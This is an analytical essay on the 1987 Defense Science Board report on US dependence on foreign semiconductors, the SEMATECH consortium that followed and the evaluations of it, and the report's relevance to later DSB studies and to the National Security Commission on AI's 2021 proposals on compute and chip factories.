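# The 1987 Defense Science Board Report on Chip Dependency as a Precedent for AI Compute Policy

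## What the 1987 task force found and recommended

*Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) warned the US Secretary of Defense that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips and, more seriously, on foreign chip technology. A Defense Science Board (DSB) task force of engineers, executives and former officials wrote the report. Norman Augustine, president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, chaired it. The DSB was a federal advisory committee that gave the Secretary independent technical advice. The task force asked the Pentagon to spend roughly $2 billion over five years, about half of it on a manufacturing institute that would belong to a consortium of US chipmakers. That idea took shape later in 1987 as SEMATECH. Governments again have to decide how much to pay, and for what, to secure a critical kind of chip, this time the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing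 power for training and running AI systems.

### Chips, chipmakers and the Pentagon in the mid-1980s

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a complete electronic circuit on a small piece of semiconducting material, usually silicon. Logic chips carry out operations on data, and a microprocessor is a logic chip that serves as a computer's central processing unit. Memory chips hold data as bits, which are zeros and ones. The Defense Science Board task force paid most attention to the dynamic random access memory (DRAM), a memory chip that a computer can read from and write to at any point. Firms made DRAMs by the million and competed largely on price and reliability. A new generation with four times the capacity arrived about every two and a half years, and each required new tooling. In 1986 the most advanced DRAM on sale held one megabit, about a million bits, and a production line for it cost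 well over $100 million.

Merchant producers such as Intel and Motorola sold chips to other companies, while captive producers, chiefly IBM and AT&T, made them mainly for their own products. Both bought manufacturing equipment from specialist suppliers, including the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The big Japanese chipmakers, including NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba, were large electronics companies that combined the two roles, using up to a fifth of their own chips and selling the rest. Their other businesses could support the chip business through a bad year. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a report from the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (Webre, 1987), traced their opening in the United States to the late 1970s, when American demand for chips grew faster than domestic supply. The Japanese companies then took a larger share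 of the US market with each new generation of memory chips.

The Pentagon cared because it planned to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces with better weapons, which increasingly meant better electronics. One example in the Defense Science Board briefing charts is a guided artillery shell with about the same chance of hitting a moving tank as 2,500 unguided rounds. The Pentagon had dominated the American chip market in the 1960s, but by 1987 it accounted for less than 10 percent of the world market by value and about 3 percent by quantity. In his covering letter, Augustine argued for public money on the grounds that the military could not do without the chip industry but ordered too little to keep it healthy.

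### The inquiry

Donald Hicks, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, ordered the study on 8 December 1985. Most of his questions concerned supply: how much existing weapons relied on semiconductors, whether domestic sources could provide those chips in peace, mobilisation and war, and whether stockpiles would work instead. He also named the memory market as a main focus, so the task force's attention to DRAMs was partly his choice.

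The task force had eleven members, including Jack Kilby, an inventor of the integrated circuit, and Erich Bloch, a former IBM executive who directed the National Science Foundation. Over about ten months, they heard more than 50 presentations and invited public comment. At Hicks's request, they were also advised by an industry group with members from Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola, IBM, AT&T and the research consortium MCC. Some of these firms stood to gain from what the task force proposed, and Robert Noyce, the adviser from Intel, testified for the Semiconductor Industry Association within weeks of the report's release. The firms' interest in the outcome is a reason to compare the task force's figures with those of analysts who had no stake in it, such as the figures in Webre's September 1987 study.

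### An argument in eight steps

The Defense Science Board task force presented its reasoning as a chain of steps, which it called the members' "considered judgments". The table lists the steps in their original order and the kind of support for each.

| Step | Basis | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. US forces depend on technological superiority to win | Judgement | Soviet advantage in numbers; stated US policy |
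| 2. Electronics is the technology with the most military leverage | Judgement | Examples of weapons; electronics' share of defence research and procurement money, about 35 percent |
| 3. Semiconductors are the key to leadership in electronics | Judgement | Chips' growing role as entire subsystems |
| 4. Competitive, high-volume production is the key to leadership in semiconductors | Inference | High fixed costs; dependence of research on sales |
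| 5. The commercial market supports high-volume production | Measured | The Pentagon's small share of purchases |
| 6. The US industry is losing leadership in commercial volume production | Measured | Market shares, above all in DRAMs |
| 7. Technology leadership, which goes with manufacturing leadership, will soon be abroad | Mostly inference | Expert rankings; counts of conference papers |
| 8. US defence will soon depend on foreign sources for the most advanced chip technology | Forecast | The preceding steps; a few existing dependencies |

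The loss of market share is the best documented finding. US merchant producers held nearly all of the DRAM market in the early 1970s and less than 5 percent of it by 1986. Three sources describe a collapse, but the exact figure is uncertain. The executive summary uses "less than 5 percent" once for the merchants' share of DRAM production and once for the US share of the newest generation only, a narrower measure. Augustine put the share at under 10 percent in the Senate Judiciary Committee hearings *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987), and Webre put it at less than a quarter in the mid-1980s.

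Whether Japan led the United States in chips as a whole in 1986 depends on which producers are counted. Among merchants, the Defense Science Board task force estimated that Japan had narrowly passed the United States that year, with slightly over 45 percent of the world market against slightly under 45. Time's *Trade Face-Off* gave 45.5 percent and 44, and noted that the United States had led by 49.1 to 26.9 as late as 1982. With captive producers included, the United States still led in 1986, by 50 percent to 39. The task force preferred the merchant figures because defence contractors bought from merchants and got little from IBM or AT&T. Those figures suit a question about supply, but they are a poor guide to what American engineers knew how to make, since two of the three US firms then producing one-megabit DRAMs were captive.

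The task force answered that objection by arguing that captive firms relied on the same equipment suppliers as everyone else and could not support an equipment industry by themselves. Those suppliers' share of the world market had also fallen, from over 90 percent in the early 1970s to less than 50 percent in 1986. Webre put their share at about 55 percent. He also found that Japanese competition explained only part of the chip industry's distress. US chip production fell by 19.4 percent between 1984 and 1985, but world production fell by 13.2 percent, so about two-thirds of the American drop would have happened even if every country had kept its share.

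### From lost memory sales to lost technology

Much of the Defense Science Board task force's argument depends on the claim that a country that stops making DRAMs in volume will go on to lose its lead in chip technology generally. The task force gave several reasons. DRAMs were the hardest chips to make competitively, so they drove advances in production methods, which other memory chips, microprocessors and signal processors then used. Volume sales also paid for research, and in American merchant firms research money had vanished along with profits. Equipment makers needed large domestic customers. If those customers disappeared, even the American firms that made specialised chips might have to buy their tools from Japan, possibly from competitors.

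Webre accepted much of this reasoning. A 256K DRAM, he explained, consists mainly of one memory cell repeated 256,000 times, so it works as a kind of test pattern that lets a manufacturer see its results clearly. Making DRAMs by the million also gives a firm many chances to learn from mistakes and raise its yield, the proportion of chips that work. But two other types of memory chip, SRAMs and EPROMs, could serve the same purpose, and many US firms still made them. IBM and AT&T made advanced DRAMs for themselves, and Texas Instruments still sold DRAMs on the open market. Webre thought the American advantage in microprocessors looked secure, because tens of millions of machines already ran software written for American designs. In his view, the United States had lost its lead mainly in memory chips for open sale and in some aspects of manufacturing technology.

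When the Senate Judiciary Committee took evidence in February 1987, Senator Patrick Leahy said that American firms were in better shape in logic chips and asked whether the study's emphasis on memory was a flaw. Ronald Kerber, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research, replied that logic chips were no less important, but that supercomputers and smart munitions needed advanced memory. His answer established a military need for memory chips, but not that logic would follow memory abroad. A week later Noyce told the committee that he supported the task force's conclusions, and also that the US industry's innovative capability was "still far superior" to Japan's. He thought its weakness was in turning inventions into products.

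The direct evidence on technology was mixed in the same way. A government working group ranked Japan ahead in most silicon products and the United States ahead in microprocessors and custom logic. It rated the two countries roughly level in manufacturing equipment, with Japan pulling away in key areas. The Defense Science Board task force described this ranking as "highly subjective". The National Research Council judged that Japan led in seven of ten key technologies for microelectronics, and in 1985 Japanese authors for the first time had more papers than Americans at the main conference on solid-state circuits. This is decent evidence that Japan had caught up in production and was passing the United States. For chips whose value lay in their design, the predicted loss was conjecture, and the task force granted that the United States "arguably" still led there, though the gap was narrowing.

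### Why the concern moved from supply to technology

Nobody had a full count of the foreign chips in American weapons. Most programme offices recorded only the country-of-origin label on a finished part, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base* (1987) suggested that this ignorance might be the worst of the problem. The Defense Science Board task force therefore worked from scattered cases. The most striking was Cray Research, whose supercomputers were important for military command and intelligence. All of their memory chips and a tenth of their logic chips came from Japan. By contrast, the Aerospace Corporation had surveyed ten systems from the Air Force's Space Division and found that only about 3 percent of semiconductor part types were foreign, though some of those were critical. For the newest weapons about to enter service, the task force put the foreign share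 at "up to several tens of percent", but that figure included chips sent abroad only for packaging and testing.

These figures measure different things, and neither represents the armed forces as a whole. The Cray figure covers one maker of very advanced machines. The Air Force survey counts types of part, so a chip counts once however many copies a system contains. The task force conceded that dependence was considerably lower than many industry experts had projected. It reasoned that weapons in service in 1986 used designs from the 1970s and early 1980s, when American chips were the best available, and that the dependence would show up in the weapons of the 1990s. That is plausible, but it also means that no survey of parts in 1986 could have confirmed the forecast.

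Earlier inquiries had mostly asked what would happen if imports stopped during a war. *US Industrial Base Dependence/Vulnerability* (Vawter, 1986), from the National Defense University, reviewed thirteen defence studies on foreign supplies. According to one, a complete cutoff would halt production of the F-16 fighter, the M-1 tank and several other systems for between 6 and 14 months. Vawter pointed out that the studies assumed the loss of all imports from all countries, and that they generally failed to distinguish foreign sources from dependencies, or dependencies from real vulnerabilities. But some of the vulnerabilities were real. For example, the Defense Department confirmed to Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *The Uncertain Lifeline* (1988), that a single German plant, thirty miles from the Czechoslovak border, made all the high-purity silicon that the United States bought for missile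 guidance chips.

The Defense Science Board task force began with this worry about parts shortages, as Hicks had asked, but soon moved on. The Pentagon could deal with a shortage by stockpiling chips or arranging a second source at home, and the members judged that buying abroad was not a critical problem as long as the country could replace the foreign supply in time. But a stockpile would not help the designers of the next weapon, because a new generation of chips appeared every two to three years. The members were also concerned that Japanese firms were moving into computers and telecommunications. A company that made both chips and computers would have good commercial reasons to keep its newest chips for its own machines and sell the previous generation to American rivals. The task force presented this as a likely business policy but did not claim it was already happening. If it did happen,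 American weapons designers in the 1990s would have to choose between foreign chips and second-best ones.

Finding 2.7 warned that chip and electronics capabilities might move to places where the Soviet Union could readily obtain the technology. The members considered this "even more critical" than the purchase of foreign parts. Soviet factories were then producing chips with a capacity of 64,000 bits, about five years behind American ones, and the American plan to offset Soviet numbers with quality relied on that kind of gap. Soviet access to the technology was a separate problem from an American shortage of chips, and a domestic manufacturing institute would do little to prevent it. None of the five recommendations addressed it directly.

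### Causes, and a disagreement over "Buy American"

The Defense Science Board task force thought that dumping, the sale of chips abroad below cost, had probably occurred but was probably not the main cause of the American industry's problems, though many in the industry blamed it. The task force gave more weight to Japan's choice of a long-term goal and its success in uniting government, companies and universities behind it. It called this "a sound business decision" that the United States could also have made. Japanese firms had put about 35 percent of sales into plant and equipment, against 20 percent for US merchant chipmakers, and about 13 percent into research and development, against 10. American managers also answered to less patient owners. Trading in the average US chipmaker's shares equalled a complete change of ownership every six to nine months, so there was little reward for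 projects that would take five years to pay off.

Noyce blamed Japanese trade practices more than the task force did. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Japan had kept its own market effectively closed, built too much capacity behind that barrier and then dumped the surplus abroad. The difference matters for policy because enforcing trade law might solve the problem if dumping were its root cause. The task force held that changes in Japanese trade practices would not be enough, so its proposals concentrated on manufacturing.

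Charles Fowler, the board's chairman, wrote in his covering memorandum that the report was unanimous, but that some members also wanted a "Buy American" policy for semiconductors and others opposed it. The report did not recommend the policy, and Fowler referred it to the Secretary for further study.

### The five recommendations and their cost

The Defense Science Board task force called the proposed Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology Institute its "principal and most crucial recommendation". Member companies would supply about $250 million to start it, and the Pentagon would support it with contracts worth about $200 million a year for five years. The institute would develop production methods, with the 64-megabit DRAM, three generations beyond the best chip then on sale, as a suitable target. It would test new manufacturing equipment under production conditions and have to sell a limited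 number of chips on the open market to prove that its methods were cheap enough. Engineers on loan from member firms would take the methods back to their companies. Only firms with beneficial ownership in the United States could join.

The other proposals were smaller. The Pentagon would pay for centres of excellence at eight universities, expand its own semiconductor research for four years, fund defence-related research chosen by its chip suppliers, and set up a forum where government, industry and universities could review progress. The task force printed no overall total, but one can be calculated from its figures.

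| Recommendation | Cost to the Pentagon per year ($ million) | Years | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing institute | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| University centres | 50 | 5 (assumed) | 250 |
| Added semiconductor research | 60, rising to 250 | 4 | about 620 |
| Research fund for suppliers | 50 | 5 (assumed) | 250 |
| Forum | 0.2 | 5 (assumed) | 1 |
| **Sum** | | | **about 2,120** |

The total of about $2.1 billion assumes that the university centres, the supplier fund and the forum would run for five years, like the institute, because the task force gave no term for them. It also assumes that added research funding would grow evenly over four years, at $60 million, $123 million, $187 million and $250 million. This fits the task force's description fairly well. If $60 million was a 25 percent increase, the existing budget was about $240 million, and four steps of roughly that size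 would double it, as the briefing charts proposed. A fifth year of added research funding at $250 million would bring the total to nearly $2.4 billion. The total excludes the companies' $250 million and an optional $100 million for a production line reserved for defence.

Contemporary estimates were close to this. Tech Monitor reported almost $2 billion over five years. Kerber told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it would take $400 million to $500 million a year, or $2 billion to $2.5 billion over five years. The defence analyst McCarten also estimated $2 billion in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, but he objected to the Pentagon providing the money. He argued that military research steered technology towards specialised uses with too little regard for cost, when the industry's problem was its failure to manufacture cheaply. He cited the Pentagon's then-current programme for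 high-speed chips, in which five of six contractors had produced designs specialised for the military.

Augustine's plan partly answered this criticism. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the institute would work mainly on commercial production problems and that defence-specific work would be secondary. Funding was harder to settle. Leahy, who also sat on the Appropriations Committee, warned Kerber that Congress would not add $400 million to $500 million a year to the defence budget, and asked which programmes would lose funding. Kerber said the department had not yet decided how to act on the recommendations but would have a plan within 60 days.

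## SEMATECH and whether the warning came true

American chipmakers were already planning a manufacturing consortium when the Defense Science Board task force recommended one. Robert Noyce of Intel told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 3 March 1987 that the industry had been developing its own ideas "in parallel" with the task force, and that its planning group had been arguing over the details for about nine months. The written statement he submitted for the Semiconductor Industry Association called the industry's project "separate but related". The project was already named SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology.

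The industry's discussions therefore went back nine months, to mid-1986, when the task force was still at work. Intel, IBM and the other chipmakers that advised the task force became founding members of SEMATECH, so the idea probably passed back and forth between the task force and the industry. The task force contributed a military reason for the government to pay. Augustine testified that he recommended public support solely on grounds of national defence. He compared asking why the government should help chip companies to asking, at the start of the Second World War, why it should buy ships when this would benefit shipbuilders. The comparison is loose, because the government would receive the ships it bought, while SEMATECH's results would go first to its member companies.

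The Reagan administration initially opposed SEMATECH as inappropriate industrial policy, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress was more worried about losing chip manufacturing to Japan. It funded the consortium through the defence authorisation act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989, which President Reagan signed. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) credits the 1987 report with an important part in the decision to make the Pentagon pay half the cost.

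### What Congress paid for

The companies disagreed about whether the consortium should make chips in volume. Noyce thought it should, because without volume production "you do not find all the problems". Others wanted a development centre that would leave volume production to the members' own factories. Jonathan Cornell of Harris Corporation, who also testified for the industry association, described a plan close to the development centre. Under it, a non-profit body would spend a little over $200 million a year, about half of it from industry. It would develop methods for DRAMs of 4 megabits by the end of the 1980s, 16 megabits in the early 1990s and 64 megabits in the middle of the decade.

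| | Task force's proposal | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money per year | About $200 million in contracts | Up to $100 million, matching industry's contribution |
| Chips for sale | A limited number, to prove costs | None; the by-laws forbade it |
| Membership | Firms with beneficial ownership in the United States | US-owned chipmakers only, until the late 1990s |
| Work with equipment makers | Testing new tools under production conditions | Testing at first, then mainly development contracts |
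| End of federal money | After five years | Fiscal 1996 |

If SEMATECH drew its full federal allowance for eight years, it received about $800 million, not far short of the $1 billion the task force had wanted for the institute. Because of its ownership rule, SEMATECH turned away a Japanese company with American operations as early as 1988. Flamm and Wang say it was NEC, while Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, say it was Hitachi.

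### The objections of 1987

McCarten's objection to the Pentagon's role had historical support. In the 1950s the Army and the Air Force each backed a method of miniaturising electronics that failed, while Texas Instruments patented the integrated circuit, at first without government support. The high-speed chip programme he criticised was also late and on course to cost nearly $1 billion, three times the original estimate. McCarten conceded that the Pentagon had greatly helped the young industry by buying 70 percent of the early chips.

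Kerber, replying for the Pentagon to a similar question from the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote that the department would attach only the conditions that procurement rules required. Congress went further and gave the Pentagon little say in SEMATECH's projects. This largely met McCarten's objection but weakened the link between the money and its military purpose. Issues in Science and Technology cites an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon that identified three needs: specialised chips in small quantities, advanced lithography, and chips made from materials other than silicon, such as gallium arsenide. SEMATECH concentrated on high-volume silicon chips, so the Pentagon paid for work on the other needs separately. Gallium arsenide chips later became essential to mobile phones, which counts against McCarten's view that military research seldom has commercial uses.

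Webre's study for the Congressional Budget Office gave a different reason for public money. Rivals can easily copy an improvement in manufacturing, so a company that pays for one may lose much of the benefit to them. Webre put chipmakers' annual spending on manufacturing research at only $200 million to $300 million and equipment makers' at $500 million. SEMATECH, then expected to spend $250 million a year, would raise the total by about a third. This estimate assumed that member companies would not cut their own research in response, which later studies gave reason to doubt. Webre thought the benefits to national security would be less direct and slower than those to industry, and warned that SEMATECH could not make military orders profitable for chipmakers.

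Smaller chipmakers also had complaints. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so companies with sales below $100 million paid more than 1 percent and those with sales above $1.5 billion paid less. Cypress Semiconductor, which made specialised chips, argued that SEMATECH favoured the technology of the big producers. Companies that stayed out also thought research half-funded by taxpayers should be open to everyone. At first, SEMATECH reserved its intellectual property for members for two years and barred equipment makers from selling jointly developed tools to non-members for one year. By the early 1990s it had dropped both rules, though members could still get new tools six to nine months early.

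### From a model factory to the equipment makers

SEMATECH's original plan to develop next-generation manufacturing technology did not last long. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, found that this aim proved hard to achieve and that SEMATECH turned to generic technology and the companies that supplied its members. According to Irwin and Klenow, SEMATECH's purchases of equipment for its own production lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, over half the budget, in 1991.

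Some members had joined for the original plan. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris, whose executive had presented the plan to the Senate, followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had given up developing advanced production methods in favour of cash grants to equipment companies. The change did address one of the task force's worries, that American chipmakers would end up buying their tools from Japanese competitors.

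Lithography was the hardest test of the new approach. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon had displaced GCA and Perkin-Elmer, which once dominated the market for lithography machines. SEMATECH and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, paid for new American machines, which became competitive, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Large American chipmakers still bought few of them. SEMATECH's rules let them buy first but did not require them to buy. They doubted that the American suppliers could build and service enough machines, and they already had good early access to the best Japanese ones. Silicon Valley Group bought Perkin-Elmer's lithography business in 1990 and struggled to find customers. In 1993 the US government objected when the company discussed sharing its technology with Canon. The Dutch company ASML bought the lithography business in 2001, in a deal worth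 $1.6 billion, and by 2011 held 70 percent of the world market.

The failure was mainly commercial, because public money produced good machines but neither SEMATECH nor the Pentagon could supply customers for them. American chipmakers still gained an alternative to Nikon and Canon, though it was a Dutch company rather than an American one.

SEMATECH probably had more success as a place where competitors could agree on what they needed. A speaker at a National Academies symposium credited it with common standards, industry-wide tool testing and technology roadmaps, which are shared forecasts of what each generation of chips will require of equipment and materials. The American roadmap became international in 1999. SEMATECH also became more international. It began working with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers in 1995 and reorganised as International SEMATECH in 1999. In the early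 2000s, five of its thirteen corporate members were foreign.

### What the evaluations found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency and now the Government Accountability Office, reviewed SEMATECH in 1991 and 1992. Irwin and Klenow report that most of the member executives it surveyed were satisfied. They valued the work on testing equipment, designing factories and controlling defects, and said they had begun to buy more American equipment. The GAO concluded in 1992 that such a consortium could improve an industry's technological position while protecting the public's interest. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for about $17 million a year. The companies were receiving a subsidised service, so their opinions are weak evidence about what would have happened without it, though good evidence that it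 was useful.

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated member companies' private rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. But as Flamm and Wang point out, the companies had never tracked these benefits consistently, so their answers were partly guesses. The researchers entered zero where a company would not guess, so they thought their result was probably too low. They did not estimate the return to the country as a whole, which is what matters for judging the subsidy.

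Irwin and Klenow asked how SEMATECH affected its members' own research spending, and they considered two possibilities. Companies might underspend on research that rivals can copy, and SEMATECH could commit them to doing more of it together. Total spending would then rise, and there would be a case for a subsidy. Alternatively, companies might have been duplicating each other's experiments, and SEMATECH could let them run each one once and share the results. Spending would then fall with no loss of knowledge, and companies would have enough reason to pay for the shared research themselves.

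Their data covered 71 companies, including six SEMATECH members, from 1970 to 1993. They compared members with non-members, allowing for each company's age, its usual research spending and conditions in each year. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending equal to between 1 and 1.8 percent of sales. At their middle figure of 1.4 percent, the drop came to about $300 million a year, based on the $20.7 billion of products that members in the sample sold in 1991. They read this drop as support for the second possibility. They also found higher profits among members, but no clear effect on investment or productivity.

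Flamm and Wang rechecked the data and found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results. One published estimate, a fall in research spending of about 1 percent of sales, should have been about 0.01 percent. The larger fall appeared only when the analysis gave bigger companies more weight. Twelve of the 71 companies in the sample did not make semiconductor devices. After adding 46 companies and five more years of data, Flamm and Wang thought that SEMATECH members had probably reduced their research somewhat, but the margins of error were very wide.

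Flamm and Wang also rejected the conclusion about subsidies. If two companies must each complete the same preliminary projects before starting on their own products, and neither can afford this alone, sharing the work may make both products worth developing and raise total research. A fall in spending is therefore weak evidence of whether a subsidy was justified. The only finding they considered certain was that many members thought SEMATECH worth the cost, since those members kept paying after federal money ended. That is convincing, but it could also mean that members would have paid for more of SEMATECH from the start.

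### The predictions against the 1990s

Augustine had warned the Senate Judiciary Committee what would happen "if we do not change the course that we are now on". The country did change course, at least in part, so where a predicted outcome did not occur, the warning may have helped prevent it. This makes it difficult to prove the task force wrong, but some of its predictions held up better than others.

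The warning came true for DRAMs. American companies never recovered their old position, and by the end of the 1990s Micron was the only large US producer. But in the early 1990s South Korea's Samsung overtook the Japanese companies that the task force had expected to win.

The wider prediction, that technology leadership would follow DRAM production abroad, failed. Intel had left the DRAM business in 1985, and in 1992 it became the world's largest chipmaker because of its microprocessors. The change in American policy cannot easily explain this, since DRAM production stayed mostly abroad and SEMATECH made no chips for sale, yet the lead in microprocessors grew. Webre's view in 1987, that software written for American designs protected that lead, was closer to the truth. A defender of the task force could reply that a few American companies still made DRAMs and that SEMATECH spread some of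 the lessons of volume production by other means. That reply would support the weaker claim that some manufacturing skill has to stay in the country, but it would not justify the central place the task force gave to DRAMs.

The United States lost the lithography market but remained strong in other chipmaking equipment, and Applied Materials, a Californian company, became the world's largest equipment maker. The fear that Japanese suppliers would keep their best tools from American chipmakers did not come true for the biggest of them, which had such good access to Nikon and Canon that they saw little reason to rescue American suppliers.

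The task force had also worried that Japanese companies would use their chips to take over computer markets, but American companies continued to lead in personal computers and in the processors and software inside them. Charles Ferguson of MIT, who testified a few days before Augustine, had gone further than the task force. He expected Japan to dominate most chip technologies and markets by the early 1990s unless policy changed greatly. He also expected X-ray lithography to dominate production by the mid-1990s, but chipmakers were still using optical lithography at the end of the decade.

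The prediction of military dependence is the hardest to assess because the task force had no full count of foreign chips as a baseline. In the 1990s the Pentagon could buy the best microprocessors from American companies. For memory chips it relied on a market led by Asian producers, and the American factories that supplied it used many Japanese lithography machines. The Pentagon therefore depended on foreign suppliers in some areas, but it did not face the general choice between foreign chips and second-best ones that Augustine had described. The Soviet Union, which had been the reason for the argument about superior weapons, dissolved in 1991.

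### Who or what deserves the credit

The American recovery has several possible explanations, and SEMATECH's timing makes it unlikely to be the main one. Irwin and Klenow found that profits in the US industry began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH was barely running and new manufacturing research could not yet have helped. SEMATECH was also small. Its 1991 budget of $233 million was about 7 percent of what the companies in their sample spent on research that year, and the sample left out IBM and AT&T. SEMATECH may well have helped sustain the recovery by improving yields and equipment, as Intel's estimate of its own savings suggests.

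The United States and Japan had signed a trade agreement earlier, in September 1986, after American companies brought cases accusing Japanese producers of dumping and US investigators found dumping margins as high as 188 percent. Japan promised to stop dumping in the United States and other countries and to open its own market. Six months later, Noyce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that dumping had essentially stopped in the United States but continued elsewhere, and that the American share of the Japanese market had fallen from about 12 percent to about 8. The Reagan administration responded in April 1987 with 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. The agreement reduced price competition in both EPROMs and DRAMs. This helped American companies more in EPROMs, which many still made, than in DRAMs, which most had already given up. Higher DRAM prices also made the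 market more attractive to Samsung.

Intel's turn to microprocessors best explains where the recovery came, because it moved the largest American producer into a product that Japanese companies could not easily copy, just as that product was becoming more important to the whole market. The fall of the dollar after 1985 also made American chips cheaper abroad. Meanwhile, Korean producers took memory sales from Japanese companies, and the collapse of Japanese share and property prices after 1990 made it harder for those companies to keep investing through losses. These last two changes would have reduced Japan's share of the world market, and so raised America's, even if American companies had not improved.

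All of this happened in one industry within about eight years, so the effects of each cause are hard to separate. The trade agreement may have left companies with more money for their SEMATECH fees, while also helping the Korean producers who then weakened Japan. Comparing members with non-members does not solve the problem. Irwin and Klenow's method removes anything that affected all American chipmakers in the same year, including the trade agreement and the dollar, but it would also remove any benefit that SEMATECH brought to the whole industry. Companies also did not join at random, and the members were mostly large. Europe offers a rough comparison. Governments there also paid for chip research in the 1980s, yet the industry association's statement of March 1987 described European companies' market share as slowly declining, so subsidy alone was evidently not enough. But Europe also had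 no company like Intel, so the comparison cannot show how much the American subsidy added.

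## How "Chip War" and the AI commission treat the episode

The Defense Science Board studied chip supply again in 2005 and 2022. By 2005 American chip companies had recovered from the Japanese challenge, but many of them hired foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, instead of making their own. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) reported that most leading-edge foundries were outside the United States and under foreign control, with IBM and possibly Texas Instruments as the exceptions. The task force feared that someone in a foreign factory could steal secrets from a chip's design or add a hidden circuit, and that no test would reliably find the change. It also feared that a foreign government might refuse to sell the United States critical chips.

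The Pentagon had already begun paying trusted foundries for an agreed amount of work, even if it used less. The 2005 task force considered this a stopgap. It wanted a national effort to offset the incentives that drew factories abroad, and stronger international controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Neither was among the 1987 report's five recommendations. The Pentagon's orders had shrunk to an estimated 1 to 2 percent of world demand, so they could do even less than before to keep factories in the United States.

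The 2005 task force repeated one part of the 1987 argument almost unchanged, calling it a "historical fact" that leading-edge research tends to follow production. This had been one of the weaker steps in the 1987 argument, and evidence from the 1990s went against it. The 2005 version was more careful in one respect, because it concerned advanced factories in general and the engineers who wanted to work near them, whereas the 1987 task force had expected the loss of one mass-produced chip to lead to the loss of the others.

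The Defense Science Board's *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* (2022) responded to rivalry with China and the pandemic chip shortages, and listed AI among the military technologies that depend on chips. The board urged the Pentagon to adopt one department-wide strategy for chips. The detailed findings and recommendations remain secret, but the task force's questions are public, including how to get trustworthy chips for both old and new weapons. One of its briefings, from Harvard Business School, had "Volume Manufacturing is Key" in its title, which was also the fourth step of the 1987 argument. The industry was closely involved, as it was in 1987, and employees of IBM, Intel and Qualcomm sat on the task force.

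### From AI to compute to chip factories

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, took up chips because of their importance to AI. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021), dated January, predicted that AI would transform all military affairs and named computing power among the future sources of advantage in battle. It also warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. The final report followed in March, and its thirteenth chapter linked AI to chip manufacturing, because the most advanced AI systems need a great deal of compute, compute comes from leading-edge chips, and the United States relied on Taiwan to make them. The historian Chris Miller (2022) wrote in *Rewire*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, that Taiwan produced almost all of the world's most advanced processor chips.

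The commissioners wanted the United States to make leading-edge chips at home and stay two generations ahead of potential adversaries. They proposed a 40 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories and roughly $12 billion for research.

The tax credit was the larger break with the 1987 report. The task force had wanted to pay for better production methods and expected companies to build their own factories, while NSCAI wanted to help pay for the factories too. In a review of Miller's *Chip War*, the economist Kenneth Flamm, who co-wrote *SEMATECH Revisited*, put the cost of a modern leading-edge production line at around $15 billion (Flamm 2024). A 40 percent credit on one such line would be worth $6 billion, more than the entire 1987 programme, which would have cost about $2.1 billion, or roughly $5 billion at 2021 prices.

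| Step | 1987 task force | NSCAI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Military aim | Offset larger Soviet forces with better technology | Stay ahead of China as AI changes warfare |
| Decisive technology | Electronics | AI |
| Critical component | Chips, with DRAMs as the measure | Leading-edge chips that supply compute |
| Industrial need | Competitive, high-volume US production | Leading-edge factories in the United States |
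| Foreign supplier | Japan, an ally and commercial rival | Taiwan, a friendly supplier on an island that China claims |
| Test of success | A US industry able to compete | A lead of two generations over potential adversaries |
| Main tools | Manufacturing institute, research money | Tax credit, research money, equipment export controls |

In both arguments, military superiority depends on one decisive technology, which in turn depends on a factory that the market will not keep in the country without help. But the military positions had partly reversed. According to NSCAI's draft, China now hoped to use AI to offset American superiority in conventional forces, much as the United States had once used electronics against the Soviet Union.

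Japan in the 1980s was a competitor, and the task force worried that Japanese companies would keep their best chips for themselves. Taiwan's foundries had no such motive, because they depended on sales to American designers. The danger was that China might attack or blockade the island. A more competitive American industry would have directly addressed the dependence on Japan, but it would reduce the risk in Taiwan's case only if it also built enough factories somewhere safer.

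A two-generation lead was new as a goal for industrial policy, but a gap of that size already existed in 1987, when Soviet memory chips were exactly two generations behind the best on sale elsewhere. Export controls, rather than the task force's proposals, were meant to protect that lead. Miller explains that American export policy in later decades generally aimed to keep countries such as Russia and China at least two generations behind in chipmaking. NSCAI therefore combined the goal of export control with the kind of public spending the task force had wanted. Its call for controls on equipment also had a precedent in the board's 2005 report.

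A lead over China and factories at home are separate goals. American companies could stay two generations ahead of Chinese ones with chips made in Taiwan, but still lose their supply in a war. The United States could also build enough factories for its own needs while China caught up. The tax credit is mainly for securing supply, and equipment controls are mainly for keeping the lead.

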